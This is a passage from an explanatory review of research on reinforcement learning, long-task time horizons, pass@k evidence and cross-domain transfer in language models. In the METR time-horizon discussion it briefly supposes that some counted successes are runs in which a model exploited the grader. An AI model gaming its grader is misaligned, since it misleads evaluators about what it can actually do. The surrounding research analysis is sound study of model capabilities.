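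"The Illusion of Thinking" compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. On small puzzles, the reasoning versions had no advantage and sometimes did worse. On medium ones they were clearly better, even when the ordinary versions were given extra attempts to match their token use. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached this size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their token limits. Including the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions did not help.

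Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most damaging objection was that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable versions of a river-crossing puzzle. In the puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, there is no solution for six or more pairs.

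He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the answer. One model had stopped partway, writing that this was to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

Output limits can't be the whole explanation. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine. He suggests that they stopped before they ran out of tokens. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had difficulty at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that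 token limits were not the main constraint.

The critics were mostly right about river crossing. When given only solvable versions, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had more difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer routes work, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. But the impossible cases don't explain every failure, because Claude had also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

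The program for 15 disks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. Apple had already found that knowing the method was not enough to solve the puzzle. Together, the experiments suggest that models in mid-2025 knew the method but could not write out hundreds of moves without a mistake. An agent that can run its own program doesn't have to write them out. Models have also since improved at writing long plans without tools. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, they wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem.

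### METR's time horizon

For long tasks, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not mean how long the model can keep working. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures, which has the form

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

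P(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 12 hours is about the highest value that is still informative. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every three and a half months.

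METR's June 2026 horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to over 270 hours, and METR doesn't regard them as robust. With this curve, a modest disagreement about results can produce a spread this wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are 20 that take 16 hours each, and β is 0.5. If the model solves 10 of them, its estimated horizon is 16 hours. If it solves 16, the estimate is 256 hours, far longer than any task in the test. The six additional successes could, for instance, be runs in which the model exploited the grader and the evaluators could not agree whether to count that as success.

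The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, depends less on the longest tasks than the 50 percent horizon does. Commenters on the forum post point out that the two used to grow at the same rate but that the 80 percent horizon has recently grown more slowly, which may mean that noise has inflated some of the latest 50 percent values.

Even a reliable increase in the horizon would not by itself show better planning. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. Its chance of success is pⁿ. If *p* rises from 0.99 to 0.995, the length of task it completes about half the time rises from 69 steps to 138. The horizon has doubled because the model makes half as many mistakes per step, and its plans may be no better than before. Learning to test its work and repair mistakes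 would also lengthen the horizon.

Human completion time also combines different kinds of difficulty. A task may take a person all day because it requires many interdependent decisions, or because it involves reading a large amount of unfamiliar code, which a model can do in minutes. The tasks are also almost entirely about software, so RL on coding could lengthen the horizon just by making the model a better programmer. To isolate planning, an evaluator would need tasks that take people equally long and require the same technical skills but differ in how much the later steps depend on early choices. A model that had become better at planning would improve most on the tasks where this dependence is strongest.

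## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

A model whose time horizon has doubled may have gained new abilities, or it may only fail less often at things it could already do. If reinforcement learning only makes existing skills more reliable, its gains will run out once the model reliably does everything its earlier training prepared it for, and further progress will need a better base model.

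### Giving a model many attempts

Researchers usually try to tell the two apart by letting each model attempt the same problem many times. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each with probability 0.02. After RL, the model solves one of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

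| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model is far better. From 35 attempts on, the base model is ahead, because it occasionally solves both problems and the trained model can no longer solve one of them. A user would nearly always prefer the trained model. But if RL had taught it to solve new problems, it should stay ahead however many attempts both models get.

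In practice nobody knows *q*, so evaluators sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random choice of *k* of them would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate of about 1 percent. In principle the rate is never zero, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Saying that a model is unable to solve a problem therefore always means that it can't solve it within some number of attempts.

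### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a range of RL-trained models from other groups and to some they trained themselves.

| Field | Starting models | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six sets, from GSM8K to AIME 2024 |
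| Coding | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

In mathematics, each model had 128 attempts per problem on most sets and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In all three fields, the RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt but were behind them at the highest number of attempts.

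The researchers also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back. The table shows the percentage solved.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
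| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning made the model four times as reliable on the problems it was trained on, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell, even among the training problems.

Before RL training, the models could already solve nearly all the problems they solved after it. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of LiveCodeBench problems that the paper lists individually, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

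The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same high probability as its own most typical answers. That check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already reach.

This is surprising because RL took game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero far beyond where they started. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go. A language model can only find rewards by trying things that pretraining has made likely, because other attempts are usually nonsense and receive no reward.

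The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence against new abilities. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods, the trained models solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent of the 821 new problems within 256 attempts, and the base model solved 69.1 percent, so the differences could be chance. The clear loss came later in the long training run. Its 450 steps of 128 problems each amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, and some of the narrowing may come from that repetition.

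### Lucky guesses

A model with many attempts can also get an answer right by chance. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. If the base model's successes after many attempts are guesses, the crossing curves are weak evidence of its ability to reason.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model did for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, with one unclear case left out, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model relied more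 on luck than the trained model did.

The curves also crossed on coding tasks, and these results answer the objection better because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. The dispute over mathematics has continued, however. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reply by Wen and others, who find that RL does encourage correct reasoning when the measure includes the reasoning as well as the answer.

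### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually give a model abilities it lacked before RL. Researchers at Nvidia argued that it could, using a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). In their view, the curves cross in fields that pretraining already covers well, such as mathematics, and RL can add much more in other fields.

The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and trained it for thousands more steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. To keep its attempts varied, they raised the upper clipping limit and skipped problems where the rollouts all succeeded or all failed. They also penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a newer version so the penalty wouldn't hold training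 back.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked the result question by question, making 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. Four of the paper's eight authors had worked on ProRL. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and never solved 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some changes in both directions are bound to be luck, since a question solved once in thousands of attempts could easily have gone unsolved, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

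Individual puzzle types differed a lot:

- On one graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the score with one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything.
- On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model led by 28 to 4 percent with one attempt and trailed by 30 to 40 percent with 1,024.
- On three other types, including a harder graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. These are the best evidence for new abilities.

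Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's argument about where RL can add most. Two larger models from other RL projects, each with 14 billion parameters, came closer to gaining as many questions as they lost. One gained 8 and lost 23, and the other gained 16 and lost 23.

ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restored progress by raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 3 percent chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 64 percent chance.

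Larger groups may also preserve solutions the model already has. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes one correct answer more likely, it can make another correct answer less likely if that answer doesn't appear among the rollouts and so isn't reinforced. In a simplified simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, Liu and colleagues found that very large groups eliminated such losses. They conclude that some apparent limits of RL come from too little exploration. However, their main result for the real model is better benchmark performance, which doesn't establish that the set of problems it can solve has grown.

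### Solutions from outside

Showing solutions to a model is a more dependable way to add them. Yue and colleagues also tested a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and it scored higher than its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given.

Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. Ordinary RL gives a model no signal on problems where every rollout fails, although those are the problems the model most needs to learn from. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem. They picked 10 problems it had barely solved and 10 it had just missed, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to those 20, and then ran GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

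That small average combines large changes in opposite directions. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by about 15 points for a Llama model and raised it by about 14 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, it also did better than the new method on two of the three tests. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. The evaluation may have cut off its long answers, in which case some of the gains could come from shorter answers. The comparison also lacks a version given the teacher's solutions without RL, so it is unclear how much RL contributed.

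Imitation doesn't always widen what a model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search tool. On the harder questions, the second search depends on the result of the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film. One copy was trained with GRPO on 200 questions, and another was trained to imitate expert search sequences for the same 200.

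| Hard questions solved (of 100) | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 64 attempts | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| With one attempt, on average | 36.3 | 33.5 | Lower than both |

This reverses the usual pattern, since RL made the agent slightly less reliable but let it solve a few more questions. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of its capabilities, but the numbers are too small to be sure. RL gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen 22 percent of the time. The original model may also have been able to solve those five questions, since a model that fails 64 times in a row may still have a success rate of 4 percent.

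The difference between RL and imitation is more convincing, with nine questions that only the RL copy solved and one that only the imitation copy solved. Imitation made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation copy typically tried 10 different sequences of searches, compared with 44 for the agent before training and 51 after RL.

Zhai and colleagues explain the effect of RL much as Yue and colleagues do. RL made the agent favour whichever of its existing strategies more often led to correct answers. It didn't teach the agent to benefit from longer chains of searches, since neither the original nor the RL-trained agent gained anything further after two searches.

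### Rewards that carry no information

Wu and colleagues cite work by Shao and others (2025) suggesting that models can benefit from noisy or even spurious rewards. In the best-known case, rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer, improved some Qwen models' scores in mathematics.

A random reward can't teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. The clipping in GRPO may explain how. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach an upper limit of 1.27 times its old probability, since that would be more than 1. Clipping therefore never blocks upward pushes on that token, but it does block downward pushes past the lower limit. Rarer tokens can reach both limits. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which raises its scores if it tends to approach mathematics sensibly.

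Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining data included the test problems or close copies of them. Almost any training that makes the model's answers more consistent could then help it reproduce solutions it had partly memorised. Morris and colleagues suspected contamination in the Qwen model they trained by changing only 13 numbers. Testing on problems newer than the pretraining data would help separate the explanations, because memorised answers could not explain any gains from random rewards on those problems.

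A higher score after RL doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. This is a particular problem for the debate about new abilities, because so much of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Four of the five models in the study by Cai and colleagues derive from Qwen, as do the ProRL model, the search agent and most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested. Two of these studies include Llama models, and the crossing curves appear with those too, so the pattern isn't unique to Qwen. But none of the experiments involves a frontier model or a coding task that takes hours.

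### Attempts that nearly succeeded

The Surge AI run, which improved Kimi K2.7 Code on six coding benchmarks, is closer to that kind of work. Mehta and colleagues examined the original model's failures on DeepSWE, where it left 83 of 113 tasks unsolved in their own evaluation. The median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature, and 84 percent of failed attempts broke none of the existing behaviour that was tested. The model could evidently do most of what the tasks required. But the remaining 14 percent of tests could involve something difficult, and one missing requirement can cause many tests to fail.

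The researchers then compared how the original and trained models attempted the same tasks, including some from two other benchmarks. They found four recurring faults in the original model's work.

In the earlier example, the original model missed a requirement and put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the request specified and passed all 137 tests.

*Narrow testing.* One task was to support default values in both named and unnamed functions. The original model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions, then tested only those. The trained model first tested the named example in the request, then several other forms.

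*Damage to existing features.* The original model stopped a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. The trained model first identified what it had to keep.

For a two-dimensional physics problem, the original model wrongly assumed that one dimension was enough and tested its program on data based on the same assumption, so the test could not reveal the mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and tested its program on that input and solution. In another task, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some.

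Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had the technical knowledge and mostly learned how to finish work. This fits their reward, which gave credit for each requirement met and none to an attempt that broke existing features. But they compared pairs of attempts at tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved, so the trained model was bound to look better. A fair count of the four faults would also include tasks the trained model failed.

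The run can't show whether RL added abilities, because each model attempted each task only once. The original model might have solved many of the same tasks with 64 attempts, especially those it had nearly finished.

### When reliability becomes ability

On a long task, even the pass@k test cannot distinguish a new ability from better reliability. Suppose again that any mistake ruins the task, but the task now has 300 steps. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about once in five million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.005 percent. If RL raises its success rate per step to 99 percent, it will finish 4.9 percent of the time, and its pass@256 is over 99.9 percent. Under the test Yue and colleagues used, this counts as a new ability, although the model could already do every step before RL.

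Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates how fast errors add up. The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones more reliable also still has some meaning when agents recover. Writing a compressor to test a decompressor, for example, is more than doing an old step more carefully. To find out whether this behavior was new, an evaluator could run the original model from that point in the task a few thousand times and count how often it did something similar. If it did so once in 20 tries, RL made an existing ability more reliable, but if it never did, RL probably added the ability.

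The distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones hardly matters to people who want the work done, because a model that finishes a long task on the first attempt can do work that a predecessor that needed many attempts could not usefully do. SWE-Marathon, for example, lets an agent work for up to 10 hours, so 256 attempts at one task could take more than 100 days of running time, and somebody would still have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

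The findings of Yue and colleagues are therefore compatible with RL having caused much of the recent progress on long tasks. If a base model can do each step 95 percent of the time, RL can improve its performance a great deal by making those steps more reliable, without adding any skill that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

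## Whether the gains carry over to other kinds of work

A model that has become reliable at coding may still be unreliable at other kinds of work. How far the gains carry over matters to both explanations of recent progress. If training on coding improves only coding, people have to write new tasks for each new kind of work. But a limited supply of human-written tasks could explain much broader progress if the training also improves other work, including the parts of AI research that aren't programming.

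### What would count as general

"General" can mean several things. It can mean that training improves a model's performance on tasks unlike those in training, which is called transfer. It can also mean that the model learns unfamiliar tasks from little experience, or that it performs about equally well across many kinds of task. A model can have one of these properties without another. For example, a company that trained one model separately on law, accounting and nursing could get similar scores on all three without any transfer between them.

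Transfer is the easiest to measure. Suppose training on subject A raises a model's score on subject B by 3 points, and training on B itself would have raised it by 10. The transfer ratio is then 30 percent:

transfer ratio = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from training on B)

The ratio accounts for how much the model could have gained on B, which makes experiments easier to compare.

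New problems from the same benchmark are a poor test of transfer. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mathematics benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems. Both scored 74.0 percent on the test, up from 68.8. Training on the test problems gave no advantage, so both copies had apparently learned something common to the whole benchmark. When copies were trained to imitate the answers instead, the one that had seen the test problems scored 64.2 percent and the other scored 23.6 percent.

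The researchers then grouped 44,785 problems by similarity of meaning, trained the model on 2,000 from the centre of one group, and tested it on problems at five increasing distances. It gained 7.25 points on the closest problems, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 points on the most distant ones. Each test set had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss amounts to two problems, but a smaller model showed the same steady decline with distance.

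### Reinforcement learning against imitation

RL usually transfers better than imitation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game and a street navigation task, then changed the rules. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In the text version, RL raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while further imitation lowered it to 1.3 percent, presumably because the model kept answering with compass directions. Models trained with RL also handled visual changes better. But RL still required some imitation beforehand, because without it the model didn't give its answers in a stable format.

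The same contrast appears across subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models with strong mathematics scores and found that only some had also improved elsewhere. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, they also found that RL on mathematics transferred better than imitation on the same problems. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), imitating 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered a small Qwen model's score on graduate-level science questions from 43.4 to 10.1 percent, while using RL on 5,000 mathematics problems instead left the score at 43.4 percent.

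A likely reason RL generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that it reinforces attempts the model wrote itself, so it changes the model's behaviour less than copying someone else's text does. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples the model imitates.

### Training on one subject at a time

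Gains from RL can transfer to other kinds of work better than gains from imitation and still transfer very little. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

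The average loss depends heavily on a few models. Three lost more than 20 points outside their training fields and one gained 24. The other 14 lost only 0.3 points on average. Eight of the 18 also got worse in their own training fields, so something other than transfer must have affected the scores.

Part of the problem may be the format of the answers. The starting version of one model, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, solved 0.5 percent of a set of short Python exercises, and the trained version solved 76.8 percent. A coding model of that size can normally write such programs, so the starting version probably failed to format them correctly. After training, the model's score also rose from 23 to 76 percent on checking statements against tables and fell from 62 to 18 percent on legal questions, though it had trained on neither task. The paper gives two different figures for this model's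 average loss, 23 and 39 points.

Hu and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one field. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It rose from 47.4 to 51.4 percent on the short Python exercises but fell from 52.0 to 44.7 percent on financial questions. When they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Whether mathematics training helps or hurts in other fields therefore depends on the model. With both models, the change outside mathematics was about 5 points lower than the gain within it.

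In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with five fields. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation on 14 million examples, then trained a separate copy in each field with 400 steps of RL. The table shows how many points each copy gained during RL. The mathematics, coding and instructions columns each average two benchmarks, and the other two columns each use one.

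| RL training in | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +20.4 | +3.1 | +15.8 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Coding | +4.7 | +8.0 | +3.9 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Science | +6.9 | +1.4 | +11.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +10.5 | +3.0 | +6.9 | +16.3 | +0.5 |
| Agent tasks | +2.5 | +4.7 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +9.1 |

Mathematics training improved science scores more than science training did, perhaps because the science questions require a lot of calculation. But training in the other four fields hardly affected the agent score, which measures how well a model calls software tools. The transfer ratio from coding to agent tasks was only 6 percent. The coding problems came from programming contests, where the model writes one program and stops, so it had no practice at using tools in sequence. Agent training produced 58 percent of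 the coding gain that coding training did.

### Between mathematics and code

Several groups report that training on mathematics helps coding more than training on code helps mathematics. Hu and colleagues found this in their controlled runs, where the copy trained on code fell from 74.7 to 70.0 percent on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models with 1.7 billion parameters that were trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions without solving the problems themselves. Mathematics training improved the models' choices between programs, but code training had a less reliable effect on their choices in mathematics.

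This asymmetry depends on how one measures it. In the selection experiment, the transfer ratio was 82 percent from mathematics to code and 34 percent from code to mathematics. In Wang and colleagues' results, the ratios were 39 and 23 percent. In points, however, code training helped mathematics more than the reverse. It raised mathematics scores by 4.7 points in both experiments, while mathematics training raised code scores by 1.7 points in the first and 3.1 in the second. The ratios favour mathematics because training directly on code improved code scores so little.

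Hu and colleagues think mathematical reasoning is the more basic skill. Toshniwal and colleagues instead point to faulty unit tests, which make code training less effective. If they are right, better tests would reduce the asymmetry. All three experiments used small models and short problems, so the results may not apply to agents working on large software projects.

### Changing the tasks and the reward separately

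Training on mathematics usually differs from training on conversation in both the tasks and the source of the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. Each run started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained, and used 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one or a reward model trained on human preferences. The last column of the table shows how often a judging model preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

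| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval, coding (%) | AlpacaEval 2, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

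Chat training, which never used a known answer, improved MATH500 scores 93 percent as much as mathematics training did, and scores on the harder AIME contests 61 percent as much. Mathematics training with a verifier improved conversation scores 45 percent as much as chat training did. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3 percent in conversation, so more checkable questions did not make up the difference.

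Correctness may still have contributed to the chat result. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences may give sound reasoning higher scores, in which case it was rewarding correctness indirectly. The conversation scores also come from a model judge, which may favour some of the same kinds of response as the reward model.

These results make it harder to credit all improvement in mathematics and coding to verifiable rewards, because feedback based on human preferences can produce much of the same gain, at least in a small model. The results don't support self-improvement as an explanation, since this feedback still comes from people.

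### From office work to software

The most surprising transfer result concerns long tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks from Surge AI, such as work with spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. A program checked the results against several criteria. None of the tasks was a software engineering task, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

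That is a net gain of 42 tasks out of 731. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it failed about 35 that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the evaluation, though a second training run might give a different result.

On the software tasks, the trained model ran formal tests in 73.3 percent of its attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and its changes averaged 112 added lines, down from 416. It also spent less time rereading information. The researchers found similar improvements in office and software work. In an office task about website traffic, the original model divided clicks by store visits, got conversion rates above 100 percent, wrote that this was strange, and continued. The trained model divided store visits by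 clicks. In a software task, the original model removed some functions without looking for code that still called them, while the trained model searched for that code and updated it.

RL may account for only part of the gains. The original model rarely completed any of the office tasks, so the researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. Before RL began, imitating a strong agent could already have taught the model to test its work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report on the same training run in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* and say that the effects of the two stages can't be separated from this run.

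The companion paper also shows that the training tasks were closer to the test tasks than "office work" suggests. Some training tasks involved terminals and the command language bash, which coding agents use routinely. Low-scoring attempts also received a minimum reward if they made enough tool calls, used several tools and finished normally. Training could therefore have taught the model to persist with a task, which would help in software too.

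Even with these reservations, since the training contained no repositories to memorise or code repairs to copy, the gains probably came from working habits that carried over, as in Surge's later coding run.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare RL with different things. Chu and colleagues compared it with training by imitation, which can damage abilities the model already has. Hu and colleagues compared it with no further training, which is harder to beat on tasks outside the field used for training.

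How far the gains carry over also depends on the starting model. Yin and colleagues started from a model with pretraining only, which almost any RL could teach to reason at length and finish its answers. Training it on mathematics, with almost no programming, raised its HumanEval score by 24 points. Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and mathematics training raised its HumanEval score by less than 4 points. Once a model has these general habits, further training probably teaches it more about the field it is trained on. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between gains inside and outside that field widened during training, then levelled off.

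The pattern of transfer makes more sense if one classifies tasks by what the model has to do rather than by subject. Contest problems and tool use both involve computers, but contest problems require a clever algorithm, while tool use requires a series of correct actions. Office tasks and software repairs look less alike, yet both require an agent to keep track of many requirements over dozens of steps. A model that has learned to check its work should improve on any task where it previously failed to do so, but checking won't give it knowledge it lacks, such as knowledge of tax law.

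### A common factor across benchmarks

Laboratories don't publish controlled transfer experiments on their leading models, so outsiders have to rely on scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best reproduce the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 155 and both have an α of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 88 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their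 tests.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The timing roughly fits the RL explanation, although OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later. Anthropic tracks its own models on a version of the index.

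Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why one number can summarise so many benchmarks. This correlation could exist without a general ability behind all the scores. Shoe size and vocabulary also rise together among schoolchildren, because both increase with age. Similarly, suppose three companies train their models on both coding and law, and the second spends twice as much on each as the first, and the third three times as much. The coding and law scores will then rise together even if training in one does nothing for the other.

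The common factor therefore shows that progress has been broad across the benchmarks in the index, but not that gains on one kind of task carried over to others. It can also hide unevenness, because a model with a high index score can still do much worse on a few benchmarks than that score would predict. And most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, which are also the easiest to use for RL.

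### Learning unfamiliar games

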